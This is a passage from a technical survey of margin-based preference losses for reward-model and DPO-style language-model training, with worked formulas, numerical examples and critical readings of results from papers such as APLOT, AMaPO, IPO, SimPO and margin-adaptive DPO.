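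The formulas suggest why the combination might help. If the soft label treats each verdict as wrong with probability α, and the loss applies it to the shifted gap Δ − m, the best gap is

m + log((1 − α)/α)

With α = 0.1, the target is 2.2 above the ensemble's strength. The margin makes the target vary by pair, and the soft label keeps it finite.

Adding margins to the whole dataset also improved performance, and the team recommends them for nearly all preference data. The team also reports a slight gain from margins on pairs whose strengths were close to zero, but this is weak evidence because a margin near zero barely changes the plain loss. The gain may be chance variation between runs.

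Adding margins also did not prevent overfitting to bad labels. The margin and plain models scored highest on the original validation set, but their accuracy fluctuated on pairs that GPT-4 had relabelled. Models that reversed or softened suspicious labels were steadier on both sets. The same difference appeared when the team trained language models on these rewards without a penalty for straying from the reference model. With the plain and margin rewards, the language model moved away from the reference rapidly and erratically late in training, whereas it moved at a steady rate with the rewards that corrected for bad labels. In these experiments, the ensemble helped mainly by correcting labels, and margins added a smaller benefit.

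### Margins from optimal transport

Optimal transport compares two sets of points by finding the plan that moves one set onto the other at the lowest total cost. Each move from one point to another has a cost, and the plan specifies how much of each point's mass goes where.

Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *APLOT*, put a batch's preferred responses in one set and its dispreferred responses in the other. The cost of moving preferred response i to dispreferred response j is

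Cᵢⱼ = γSᵢⱼ + (1 − γ)(1 − σ(rᵢ⁺ − rⱼ⁻))

where S is the similarity of the two responses in the reward model's own embeddings, and rᵢ⁺ and rⱼ⁻ are their current scores. The cost is high when two responses look alike and the model barely separates them. The weight γ balances the two parts and worked best at 0.5. If Tᵢⱼ is the mass that the plan moves from i to j, the margin for pair i is

mᵢ = Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ

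The method needs no extra labels or models, but for each batch it has to compare every preferred response with every dispreferred one and solve a transport problem.

Li and colleagues want hard pairs to have larger margins. The published formula does not guarantee this, because the plan is chosen to minimise the total penalty, and the formula heavily penalises moving a preferred response to the rejected response in its own pair when the two are similar. For example, suppose a batch contains two pairs. The first is hard, with scores of 1.2 and 0.7 and a similarity of 0.9. The second is easy, with scores of 2.0 and −1.0 and a similarity of 0.3. Responses to different prompts have a similarity of 0.1.

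| Preferred response | Cost to the hard pair's dispreferred response | Cost to the easy pair's dispreferred response | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard pair | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.066 |
| Easy pair | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.079 |

The plan moves about 94% of each preferred response's mass to the other prompt's dispreferred response, and the easy pair gets the larger margin. These margins include the small term that Li and colleagues add to spread out the plan. The transport cost also depends on score differences between prompts, so adding a constant to both scores for one prompt changes the margins, although such a shift is normally harmless.

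The size of the margins is also unclear. If every response has an equal share of the mass, the margins cannot exceed 1/B, or 0.008 for a batch of 128, which would have almost no effect on the loss. A simpler version, PointMargin, adds up the costs without a transport plan, so its margins could reach 128. The code may rescale one or both. As published, the two methods differ greatly in margin size as well as in how they match responses, so comparing them does not isolate the value of optimal transport.

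The table shows the accuracy of a two-billion-parameter reward model trained on 40,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback. The other three tests use different data. Label smoothing softens every label by the same amount, and the ensemble combines several reward models when scoring.

| Method | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 64.5 |
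| Fixed margin of 1 | 69.6 | 69.8 | 71.0 | 66.1 |
| Label smoothing | 68.5 | 68.8 | 71.9 | 61.1 |
| Ensemble | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 | 65.2 |
| APLOT | 73.8 | 81.3 | 75.2 | 74.1 |

The lead over a fixed margin is large, but Li and colleagues copied the other results from an earlier paper, so differences in training could explain some of that lead. The gains were smaller in a test with 20,000 comparisons from another dataset and 20% label noise. APLOT averaged 76.2% on the first three tests, against 74.0% for a fixed margin and 72.4% for the plain loss. Most of its lead over the plain loss came from HHH-Alignment, where the reported scores are consistent with a test set of 192 pairs.

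An eight-billion-parameter general chat model trained with APLOT on more data scored 92.1 on RewardBench. Skywork, an existing reward model of the same size, scored 92.5, and further training with APLOT raised its score to 94.4. No version of Skywork had the same further training without the margins, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from them.

### Asking which preference is stronger

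Annotators may find it easier to compare two preferences than to rate the strength of one. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) collect judgements of whether A's advantage over B is greater than C's advantage over D. The two preferences can come from different prompts. The idea follows MACBETH, a decision-analysis method from 1994 that builds a numerical scale from comparisons of differences.

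If the first preference is stronger, the gap between A and B should exceed the gap between C and D. The current gap on the weaker preference therefore becomes the margin for the stronger one:

−log σ(Δ_strong − m), with m = Δ_weak held constant

With gaps of 0.5 on the stronger preference and 0.8 on the weaker one, the loss is 0.85 and its slope is −0.57. Training must hold the weaker gap constant, because it could otherwise lower the loss by shrinking that gap or even reversing the weaker preference. To keep training stable, Chittepu and colleagues limit the margin to between 0 and 10 and calculate it with a slowly updated copy of the model.

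Each question asks which of two preferences is stronger, and the pairs can be chosen at random or by iterative sampling. Random pairing gives strong preferences more influence, because only the stronger preference in each question receives a gradient. With twice as many questions as preferences, each preference appears in four questions on average. A preference at the 90th percentile of strength is the stronger one in about 3.6 of them, and a preference at the 10th percentile in about 0.4. Iterative sampling compares every preference with two weaker ones, which gives all preferences equal influence but requires extra questions to find the weaker ones.

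The paper gives a loss for reward models, but all its experiments use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has its own adaptive-margin methods, such as AMaPO. The main experiment trained a three-billion-parameter model on the UltraFeedback data and used the difference between two responses' ratings to determine which preference was stronger. The table gives averages over six random seeds. UltraRM, a larger reward model, judged which answers beat those from plain DPO.

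| Loss | Accuracy on held-out pairs | RewardBench | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 71.15 | 75.46 | – |
| Margin of 1 | 71.18 | 75.78 | 54.9 |
| Rating difference as margin | 71.85 | 77.45 | 61.3 |
| Loss scaled by rating difference | 72.05 | 77.13 | 53.7 |
| Preference over preferences, iterative | 79.97 | 76.73 | 57.8 |
| Preference over preferences, random | 71.09 | 78.87 | 62.4 |

Random pairing slightly outperforms the exact rating differences on the last two measures. Iterative sampling has by far the highest accuracy on held-out pairs but produces worse answers. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that it learns weak preferences at the expense of strong ones. But giving every preference equal influence can't explain its lead in accuracy over plain DPO, since plain DPO also uses every preference equally often.

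The method is meant for data without ratings, so the team also had GPT-4.1-mini answer questions about 5,000 preferences. Random pairing then won 62.2% of comparisons with plain DPO, against 56.9% for margins taken from the ratings, although RewardBench scores were about the same. Training needs only one extra pass through a model to calculate each margin. Labelling takes more work, because each question involves reading four responses, and 5,000 preferences produced about 10,000 questions.

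The noise tests raise doubts about where the gains come from. When the team randomly reversed 10%, 30% and 50% of the answers, the iterative method's accuracy rose slightly as the share increased. Answers contain no information about strength when half of them are reversed at random, so the method's high accuracy at that level must have another cause. Win rates, however, fell as more answers were reversed.

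In another test, errors were more likely when two preferences had similar strengths. At the highest noise level, when the strengths differed by two rating points, the answer to which preference was stronger stayed correct only 53% of the time. Random pairing still won 59% of comparisons with plain DPO, more than the 56% at the lowest noise level. The team interprets this as robustness to noise, but it may also mean that much of the gain comes from using other pairs' gaps as margins, whether or not those pairs are weaker.

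Asking two questions per preference also doubles the amount of training, which could matter. On the full dataset, the team gave the other methods a second pass through the data, and the best of them reached a win rate of 59.5%, still below 62.4%. The team reports a larger advantage with only 7,500 preferences. Eight questions per preference gave a win rate of 77%, compared with 60% for rating differences. But one question per preference, which matches the other methods' training, gave a win rate of 57%. The 17-point advantage may therefore come partly from longer training.

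### Which errors the margins reinforce

A small or negative gap can mean that the model is wrong, the label is wrong or the two responses are equally good. Setting a larger margin for such a pair assumes that the model needs to learn from it, while setting a smaller one assumes that the label contains little information.

| Method | Effect on a pair with a small gap | Source of the margin |
|---|---|---|
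| Batch average | Larger demand | The model's own gaps |
| Ensemble strength | Smaller margin | Ten other reward models |
| APLOT | Larger margin intended | The model's own scores and embeddings |
| Preference over preferences | Smaller margin if a judge also finds the preference weak | The model's own gaps, ordered by the judge |

If an ensemble overrates long answers, a new model trained with its margins will learn to overrate them too. For example, the better response might truly lead by 1 in each of two pairs. In the first pair, the better response is long, and the ensemble puts it ahead by 4. In the second, it is short, and the ensemble puts it behind by 2. If the new model has both gaps right, the plain loss has a slope of −0.27 on each pair, but with the ensemble's margins of 4 and −2, the slopes are −0.95 and −0.05. The pair that fits the bias then has 20 times the influence of the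 pair that contradicts it. Using ten models doesn't prevent this if they share the bias, which is likely when only the order of their training data differs.

The batch average has the opposite effect. If the reward model overrates long responses, pairs won by short responses get a larger push because their gaps are small. This corrects the bias as long as the labels are right, but it also reinforces wrong labels. In preference over preferences, an outside judge decides which gap should be larger, so the model's scores determine the size of each margin but not the order. A judge biased toward long answers could still pass on that bias, because it would rate their wins as stronger.

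The papers control for these problems to different degrees. Wang and colleagues checked ensemble strengths against GPT-4's labels on held-out pairs, which would reveal many errors but not biases that GPT-4 shares. Li and colleagues tested randomly reversed labels and compared APLOT with a fixed margin, while Qin and colleagues did neither. Random reversals don't test for a shared bias, because such a bias would distort many labels in the same direction.

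Chittepu and colleagues included the widest range of checks: a fixed margin, rating-based margins, longer training and two kinds of noise. Their main judge, UltraRM, was trained on the same UltraFeedback data as the models it judged, so it may share their biases. They also used a separate benchmark, AlpacaEval, with its adjustment for answer length. Random pairing scored 14.2%, against 11.7% for plain DPO and 12.4% for rating-based margins, so longer answers don't explain its lead there. When GPT-4.1-mini supplied the strength judgements, random pairing scored 11.1% and rating-based margins 10.4%, a difference within the margin of error.

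## Training a language model directly on preference gaps

A language model gives every response a probability, so its log-probabilities can be used as scores. Training on the gaps between these scores takes one stage, instead of fitting a reward function and then training a policy on it. As with reward functions, the loss can be hinge or logistic, with no margin, one margin for all pairs, or a different margin for each pair. But the gap between two log-probabilities also determines how much more often the model writes one response than the other, so a gap that grows too large directly changes the model's behaviour.

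### The implicit reward

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, starts from the usual goal of policy training, which is to earn reward without straying far from a reference model. For each prompt, the policy π maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π₀)

where π₀ is the reference model, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π has moved from π₀, and β is the price of moving. The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward:

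π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Any other policy falls short of this one by β times its divergence from it. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is infeasible to calculate for a language model because it is a sum over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the gap between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The remaining term, β log(π/π₀), is the implicit reward, which DPO uses in the Bradley–Terry loss.

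Suppose A and B are the only possible responses and the reference model writes them equally often. If the reward is 1.2 for A and 0.7 for B, and β = 0.5, the best policy writes A 73.1% of the time. The implicit rewards are then 0.5 × log(0.731/0.5) = 0.19 for A and −0.31 for B. Their gap is 0.5, the same as the gap between the original rewards. With β = 0.1, the same gap makes the best policy write A 99.3% of the time.

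### Five losses on one pair

A response's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments that the model generates one at a time. In this section's example, the preferred response is twice as long as the other.

| Response | Tokens | log π | log π₀ | log(π/π₀) | log π per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 40 | −60 | −62 | 2 | −1.5 |
| Dispreferred | 20 | −36 | −34 | −2 | −1.8 |

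The next table applies the five best-known losses to this pair. Here n is the number of tokens, and β is 0.1 except for SimPO, where it is 2.5. The ODPO margin is 0.75 times the grade, for a pair graded "better". Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) used this ODPO rule and the SimPO settings when they reran the older methods in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*. The SLiC-HF margin of 1 is only an illustration.

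| Method | Score | Loss | Margin or target | Reference model | Gap Δ | Loss on the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLiC-HF (2023) | log π | max(0, m − Δ) | constant, 1 | no | −24 | 25 |
| DPO (2023) | β log(π/π₀) | −log σ(Δ) | none | yes | 0.4 | 0.51 |
| IPO (2024) | log(π/π₀) | (Δ − 1/(2β))² | target of 5 | yes | 4 | 1 |
| ODPO (2024) | β log(π/π₀) | −log σ(Δ − m) | set by the grade, 1.5 | yes | 0.4 | 1.39 |
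| SimPO (2024) | (β/n) log π | −log σ(Δ − m) | constant, 1.375 | no | 0.75 | 1.05 |

The losses are in different units, so their sizes cannot be compared across rows, but the signs of the gaps can. SLiC-HF badly misorders the pair because a 40-token response is nearly always less probable than a 20-token one. (Its second term, omitted here, keeps the model close to its earlier training.) DPO orders the pair correctly because training has made the preferred response more probable than it was under the reference model, and the other less probable. ODPO is the Llama 2 margin loss with implicit rewards as scores.

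DPO has no margin on the implicit rewards, but it has one on the log-probabilities. In *AMaPO*, Deng, Feng and Lei (2025) rewrite the DPO loss with β log π as the score and the reference model's gap as the margin. For the example pair, the score gap is 0.1 × (−24) = −2.4 and the margin is 0.1 × (−28) = −2.8. The gap exceeds the margin, so DPO counts this pair as correctly ordered even though the dispreferred response is still far more probable under the model.

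### Unanimous preferences

Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) because, as Rho (2025) recounts in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, a unanimous preference implies an infinite reward gap, and DPO keeps widening the gap in log(π/π₀) between the two responses to match it. The table shows the gap in log(π/π₀) that minimises each loss when β = 0.1 and the model can set each pair's gap freely. For DPO, this gap is the log-odds of the preference divided by β. For IPO, minimising the squared loss averaged over both verdicts gives (2p − 1)/(2β), where p is the share of annotators who prefer A.

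| Share preferring A | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 70% | 8.5 | 2.0 |
| 95% | 29.4 | 4.5 |
| 100% | no limit | 5.0 |

A gap of 5 multiplies the odds of A against B by 148 compared with the reference model, while a gap of 29.4 multiplies them by about six trillion. Most datasets have a single verdict per pair, so all their pairs fall in the last row. Raising β does not help DPO for these pairs, because an infinite gap divided by any β is still infinite, and the penalty for leaving the reference model becomes ineffective. In IPO, doubling β halves the target for every pair, including unanimous ones.

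When each pair has only one preference judgement, IPO's fixed target is the same whether one response is far better or barely better. IPO also penalises gaps larger than the target, so a gap of 8 has a loss of 9, compared with 1 for the example pair's gap of 4. A hinge loss with its margin at 5 would be zero at both 5 and 8. In later comparisons, IPO did worse than DPO on instruction-following in all four of Deng and colleagues' set-ups, and Rho found it the weakest method on a summarisation task.

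### What length does to a margin

A margin on summed log-probabilities is harder to meet with short responses. With β = 0.05 and a margin of 1, the gap in log(π/π₀) between the two responses must reach 20. If both responses have 20 tokens and training moves them equally in opposite directions, each token's log-probability must change by 0.5 on average. With 400 tokens each, the average change is only 0.025. The model can then meet the margin through small shifts in hundreds of tokens, many of which may be unrelated to why the annotator preferred the response.

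SimPO, by Meng, Xia and Chen, divides a response's log-probability by its number of tokens, so the margin applies to the average per token. This division also gives each token in the example's 20-token response twice the weight in the gradient of a token in the 40-token one. SimPO drops the reference model, which saves memory but removes the comparison with the model's probabilities before training.

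Khorasani and colleagues keep the reference model and normalise log(π/π₀) by length. They then multiply the result by 0.05 × 364.5 = 18.225, where 364.5 is the median response length in their HelpSteer3 training data, so that a response of that length has the same score as before. The example's responses are much shorter, so the gap between their scores rises from 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 to 18.225 × (0.05 + 0.1) = 2.73. The normalised scores therefore already meet a margin of 2, while the summed scores fall far short of it.

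### AMaPO's batch margins

Deng and colleagues argue that a constant margin wastes effort on pairs the model already orders correctly, while DPO's reference term can leave misordered pairs with too small a push. AMaPO keeps SimPO's score but sets a margin for each pair from the average gap in the batch, as the method of Qin, Feng and Yang did for reward models. If the batch has average gap μ and standard deviation s, a pair with Δ below μ gets the margin

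m = β e^t, with t = μ(μ − Δ)/s

and a pair at or above the average gets none. Training treats the margin as a constant when it calculates gradients.

The table applies this to the batch used earlier for Qin and colleagues' method, with gaps that average 0.8. It uses β = 3, which worked best in Deng and colleagues' test.

| Gap | Margin | Slope without margin | Slope with margin |
|---|---|---|---|
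| 2.5 | 0 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| 1.2 | 0 | −0.23 | −0.23 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | −0.38 | −0.96 |
| −1.0 | 9.4 | −0.73 | −1.00 |

The margin jumps from 0 to at least 3 as soon as a pair drops below the average. Below that point the slope is already close to its maximum, so the exact size of the margin hardly matters, and AMaPO gives every below-average pair nearly the maximum slope. If the batch average is negative, which could happen early in training, the factor μ in the published formula changes the sign of t, so pairs above the average get the margin and the worst pairs get none.

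Deng and colleagues trained Llama 3 and Mistral models, starting from both a base and an instruction-tuned version of each. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which estimate how often a judge model would prefer the trained model's answer to a standard answer of the same length.

| Method | Llama, base | Llama, instruct | Mistral, base | Mistral, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
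| SLiC-HF | 12.3 | 26.9 | 10.9 | 24.1 |
| IPO | 14.4 | 35.6 | 11.8 | 20.3 |
| DPO | 18.2 | 40.3 | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| SimPO | 22.0 | 44.7 | 21.5 | 32.1 |
| AMaPO | 26.4 | 46.1 | 24.3 | 34.5 |

AMaPO beat SimPO in every column, by 1.4 to 4.4 points. It also ordered RM-Bench pairs more accurately, by 0.6 to 1.7 points. On the hardest RM-Bench pairs, where the better response has the worse style, AMaPO was right on at most 25.4% and DPO on at most 18.7%, both well below the 50% expected from guessing. The adaptive margin therefore did little to stop the models from favouring style.

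The ablations don't support every part of the formula. Removing both the exponential and the division by the standard deviation lowered the base Llama model's win rate from 26.3% to 20.7%, below SimPO's, but raised the instruction-tuned model's from 46.1% to 47.2%. Giving margins to above-average pairs as well raised it to 48.6%, the highest for that model, although its score on another benchmark, MT-Bench, fell from 7.2 to 6.7. Deng and colleagues conclude that all the components are needed for consistent results, but for the instruction-tuned model three of the four reduced versions had higher win rates than the full method.

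Larger gaps do not reliably produce better answers. *RMO* (Ru, Huang and Zhang, 2026) adds to the DPO loss a sigmoid loss whose margin is the median gap. As the weight of this added loss rose from 0 to 3 on a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the gaps kept growing and the model ordered more pairs correctly, but win rates peaked at a weight of 2 and then fell.

### Margin-adaptive DPO changes the weight

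Despite its name, Rho's method does not subtract a margin. It trains a separate reward model, takes the gap G that this model gives each pair, and multiplies the pair's DPO loss by

σ(cG)/σ(G)

The coefficient c is above 1 when G is small, to strengthen subtle preferences, and below 1 when G is larger than a threshold τ, to weaken obvious ones. Suppose the reward model is right and the data contain both verdicts on a pair at the Bradley–Terry rate, so that a share σ(G) favours the better response. The weight changes this share to σ(cG), so the policy learns a gap of cG. With G = 1 and c = 4, it learns a gap of 4, as though 98% of annotators had preferred the better response instead of 73%.

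With one verdict per pair, the weight mostly works by reducing the influence of labels. At c = 4, it raises the loss by at most 42% on a pair where the reward model agrees with the annotator, but it falls to 0.07 when the reward model mildly disagrees (G = −1). The method then resembles the ensemble margins of Wang, Zheng and colleagues, which also nearly removed the influence of disputed labels on training. Rho calculates G on the same pairs used to train the reward model, which may already have fitted wrong labels among them.

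For strong disagreements, the formula would give very large weights, such as 147 when G = −10 and c = 0.5. Rho therefore sets the weight to 1 whenever G is at or below −τ. In a stress test, Rho reversed the labels of 30% of the training pairs, choosing pairs with large gaps. Gradients stayed close to those of plain DPO with the cap, whereas they spiked by orders of magnitude without it.

The cap keeps training stable, but it restores full weight to the labels that are least probable under the reward model and removes most of the intended damping. If G = 8, c = 0.5 and τ = 7, Rho's formula for the learned gap gives 4. But the rare opposite labels on this pair have G = −8 and keep a weight of 1, so the best gap is 7.98. The claim that the policy learns cG holds only for pairs below the threshold.

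Rho tested the method by training a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to summarise Reddit posts. A language model judged each pair of summaries in both orders, and a win counted only if it chose the same summary both times. On 1,000 held-out posts, wins over plain DPO exceeded losses by 31 to 35 percentage points, depending on the amount of randomness in text generation. Against β-DPO, which adjusts β for each batch, the lead was 2 to 11 points.

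Amplifying subtle preferences accounts for most of the gain. Against the untrained model, a version that did only this had a net win rate of 80–83%, compared with 48–52% for a version that only weakened obvious preferences and 42–45% for plain DPO. The full method clearly beat the amplification-only version in only one setting, by 5.2 points when responses were generated without randomness. Sampling error on 1,000 comparisons is two to three points. A smaller β also widens the gaps on subtle pairs, so it might have improved plain DPO, but Rho tried only three values, the smallest being 0.01.

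Results for competing methods also vary greatly between research groups. β-DPO was the strongest rival in Rho's experiment. But when Khorasani and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with their own version of β-DPO, its answers were more than twice as long as plain DPO's and beat them only 8.7% of the time. On a smaller model and dataset, the same method won 57.6% of comparisons. A new method's lead over one rival is therefore weak evidence unless that rival performs about as well as it does in other studies.

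### Margins and prompt noise

Some prompts are vague enough that annotators disagree about what a good answer would be. Khorasani and colleagues allow for this by giving each prompt a noise scale q, which divides the gap. The margin can go outside the division or inside it:

outside: Δ/q − m

inside: (Δ − m)/q

Either number then replaces Δ in the logistic loss. With a scaled reward gap of 2, a margin of 3 and a noise scale of 2, the first number is 2/2 − 3 = −2, which gives a loss of 2.13, and the second is (2 − 3)/2 = −0.5, which gives a loss of 0.97.

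With the margin outside, a noisier prompt needs a larger gap, and the result reaches zero only when Δ = mq, which is 6 here. This placement suits a grade that means "the difference stood out clearly from the noise". If the grade measures the difference in quality itself, the margin fits better inside, where the required gap stays at 3 and noise only softens the penalty for missing it. Apart from a constant factor, this second version is the softened hinge with κ = 1/q. Its slope at Δ = m is −1/(2q), which is −0.25 for a noise scale of 2 and −1 for a noise scale of 0.5.

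Comparisons alone cannot separate the noise scale from the scale of the scores. For the inside version, Khorasani and colleagues prove that known margins, together with the value of (Δ − m)/q for every comparison on a prompt, determine the noise scale q unless the margins can be written as differences between fixed numbers, one for each response.

For example, let A, B and C have true scores of 4, 2 and 0, with q = 2. If the margins are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C, the values are 0.5, 0.5 and 1. But q = 1 with gaps of 1.5, 1.5 and 3 gives the same values, so they don't determine q. These margins are the differences between the numbers 2, 1 and 0, assigned to A, B and C. If all three margins are 1 instead, no such numbers exist, because 1 + 1 is not 1, and the values become 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Adding the first two and subtracting the third cancels the gaps and leaves −1/q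 = −0.5, so q must be 2. The gaps always pass Gaikwad's loop test, so the margins must fail it for the values to determine q.

Almost no real prompts meet this condition. A prompt with a single comparison cannot meet it, and 22,112 of the 22,756 training prompts in HelpSteer3 have only one pair of responses. Leaving aside comparisons of a response with itself, 12 prompts in HelpSteer3 and none in HelpSteer2 meet the condition. The theorem also assumes that the values are known, but annotators supply only grades.

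In practice, the team therefore estimates q with a small network that takes features of the prompt as input and can pool information across prompts:

1. Divide the prompts into five groups and train five auxiliary models with graded margins, each on four of the groups.
2. Have each model calculate the gaps for the group it did not see.
3. Fit the network to these gaps, with q kept between 0.5 and 2 and averaging 1 (as a geometric mean).
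4. Freeze the network and train the final model.

The fit lowers q where the auxiliary models exceed the margin and raises q where they fall short. A high q may mean that the prompt is vague, that the task is hard or that the auxiliary models are poor at the task. Varying length can also raise q if the scores are summed, even when every per-token gap exactly meets its margin. In an earlier version that learned q along with the policy, q ended up close to its upper limit of 2 for nearly every prompt because most gaps were below their margins.

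Other results suggest that q does not measure disagreement between annotators. The team trained a similar network to predict how much annotators' grades varied on each pair, but its predictions for held-out prompts had a correlation of only 0.015 with the actual variation. A model trained with those predictions as noise scales still beat plain DPO in 54–56% of comparisons.

The main experiment trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on HelpSteer3. For AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1 compared each model's answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's. GPT-4.1 is not AlpacaEval's usual judge, so the figures are not comparable with those in Deng and colleagues' table. For the last column, the Skywork reward model compared each model's answers to 800 HelpSteer3 prompts with those of plain DPO.

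| Method | AlpacaEval, length-controlled win rate (%) | Win rate against DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 16.39 | – |
| SimPO | 15.30 | 58.94 |
| ODPO (0.75 per grade) | 17.29 | 52.81 |
| Graded margin (1 per grade) | 15.72 | 54.75 |
| Graded margin outside, learned noise | 15.80 | 53.31 |
| Graded margin inside, learned noise | 16.98 | 55.81 |
| Graded margin, length-normalised | 17.83 | 56.56 |
| Graded margin inside, learned noise, length-normalised | 21.62 | 65.31 |

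The full method scores 21.62%, well ahead of DPO at 16.39% and SimPO at 15.30%, and its answers were slightly shorter than theirs on average. Most of the gain appears only when learned noise and length normalisation are combined. Learning q adds 3.8 points on AlpacaEval with length normalisation, compared with 1.3 points without it. In a direct comparison of the two length-normalised versions, the one with learned noise won 57.7% of the time (95% interval 54.3% to 61.0%).

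The evidence for the graded margin itself is weaker. Adding a graded margin to plain DPO slightly lowered the AlpacaEval score, and no version has both length normalisation and learned noise but no margin. ODPO and the graded-margin version differ only in whether each grade adds 0.75 or 1 to the margin, yet their scores are 1.6 points apart. On HelpSteer2, margins of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 per grade gave win rates of 54.5%, 60.3% and 54.2%, but with only 224 prompts, each figure is uncertain by about six points.

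The experiments also don't show whether the margin belongs inside or outside the division. The two eight-billion-parameter versions used noise scales from different auxiliary models, and in a one-billion-parameter test each version won on one of two sets of prompts. Removing the constraint on the average of q changed the full method's win rate by less than 0.1 points, and removing the penalty on extreme values as well lowered it by 0.7 points.

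All the main results come from one training run per method, and the interval above covers only the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. The method also requires training five extra models. The team matched the number of updates for the final model but not total computing time.

### Which methods differ in more than name

Gaikwad's 2025 paper tests whether preference losses with different names are equivalent. It checks each method for three properties: the gap is a difference between single scores, the weight on a pair depends only on the prompt, and the loss preserves the order of the gaps. A method with all three can be reduced to a standard form, and methods with the same form count as equivalent. Of 33 methods, 25 reduce to 14 standard forms. Ten methods share DPO's form, including SPPO and Nash-MD, whose inventors derived them from game theory. Gaikwad puts SimPO in the same class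 as ORPO, which compares odds instead of log-probabilities. IPO and the related IPO-MD share another form, and SLiC-HF has its own.

Gaikwad defines ORPO's odds from the probability of the whole response. For the example pair, these odds are higher for the dispreferred response, while SimPO's per-token score is higher for the preferred one. The two methods agree only if ORPO also uses a per-token average. Gaikwad defines methods as equivalent if they rank responses in the same order. By that definition, DPO and IPO should be equivalent too, since their scores differ only by the factor β. The standard form separates them because it also includes the loss.

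That separation is useful for language models because the size of a policy's gaps affects how often it writes each response. Gaikwad notes that even equivalent methods can have different gradients and reach different parameters.

Gaikwad does not classify ODPO or the newer variable margins, but the same tests apply to them. A constant margin, like SimPO's, is part of the loss. A grade-based margin preserves the standard form only if it can be written as the difference between two numbers, one for each response, which is the same condition that prevents the noise scale from being identified. Any margin can be written this way when each prompt has only one pair. Subtracting such a margin is equivalent to running plain DPO with a reference model that already favours the preferred response. Most of the HelpSteer data has one pair per prompt, so ODPO on that data is DPO with a different reference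 model, and the grades affect how far the trained model has to move from the original reference on each pair.

AMaPO and margin-adaptive DPO differ substantively from DPO. In AMaPO, the margin for a pair depends on which other pairs are in the batch, so the same two responses can get different gradients at the same stage of training. Margin-adaptive DPO gives pairs on the same prompt different weights. Khorasani and colleagues' noise scale depends only on the prompt, so it passes Gaikwad's test for weights. It changes how strongly each prompt affects training, which mattered more than the margin in their experiments.

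## Treating the preferred and the dispreferred response unequally

A loss that depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses can fall even when both log-probabilities fall, if the dispreferred one falls further. Suppose that training takes the preferred response's log-probability from −100 to −110 and the dispreferred response's from −105 to −130. The gap grows from 5 to 20. If the starting model is the reference, the DPO loss with β = 0.1 drops from 0.69 to 0.20. But the model is now about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times less likely to write the preferred response. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for cases where the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls along with the loss.

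Lowering the scores of both responses by the same amount has no effect when the scores come from a separate reward function. But a language model's probabilities must add up to one, so any probability the two responses lose goes to other responses, which the loss does not include. Most remedies treat the two responses differently in the loss, for example by adding a term for the preferred response alone.

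### Why the two probabilities move together

A language model uses the same parameters for both responses, so a training step that lowers one usually moves the other too. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, work out by how much. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, which point in the directions that raise each of them fastest. After one small DPO step,

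change in log π(y⁺) ≈ C(‖g⁺‖² − g⁺ · g⁻)

change in log π(y⁻) ≈ C(g⁺ · g⁻ − ‖g⁻‖²)

where C is positive. Subtracting the second line from the first gives C‖g⁺ − g⁻‖², so the gap never shrinks. But the preferred response rises only if g⁺ · g⁻ is below ‖g⁺‖², and the dispreferred one falls only if g⁺ · g⁻ is below ‖g⁻‖². Yuan and colleagues call this dependence gradient entanglement.

For example, let g⁺ = (1, 0), g⁻ = (2, 1) and C = 1. The product g⁺ · g⁻ is 2 and the squared lengths are 1 and 5, so the log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses change by −1 and −3. If the two gradients are swapped, the changes are +3 and +1, and both responses become more likely. This is dangerous in safety training, where the dispreferred response may be harmful. Yuan and colleagues observe that the dispreferred response often has the longer gradient, which makes it more common for both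 responses to become less likely.

The gradients for the two responses point in similar directions when the responses share many words. For example, a model might give "sentiment" a probability of 0.9 after "Positive" in the preferred response and 0.8 after "Negative" in the dispreferred one. Training pushes the word up in the preferred response and down in the other, each time in proportion to one minus its probability, so the downward push is twice as strong. If the model treats the two contexts alike, "sentiment" becomes less likely in both responses, and only the probability of the first word, where the responses differ, moves in the intended direction.

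Yuan and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. The probability of the preferred response rose only when each response was a single token. It fell when the word "sentiment" followed the label in both responses, and fell more when a longer shared phrase followed it.

They also trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on comparisons of Reddit summaries. With DPO, the log-probabilities of both the preferred and the dispreferred response tended to fall. With SimPO and IPO, the per-token average log-probabilities of both tended to fall. With four methods that add a term for the preferred response, including DPO-Positive and SLiC-HF, the log-probability of the preferred response rose consistently.

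### Where the lost probability goes

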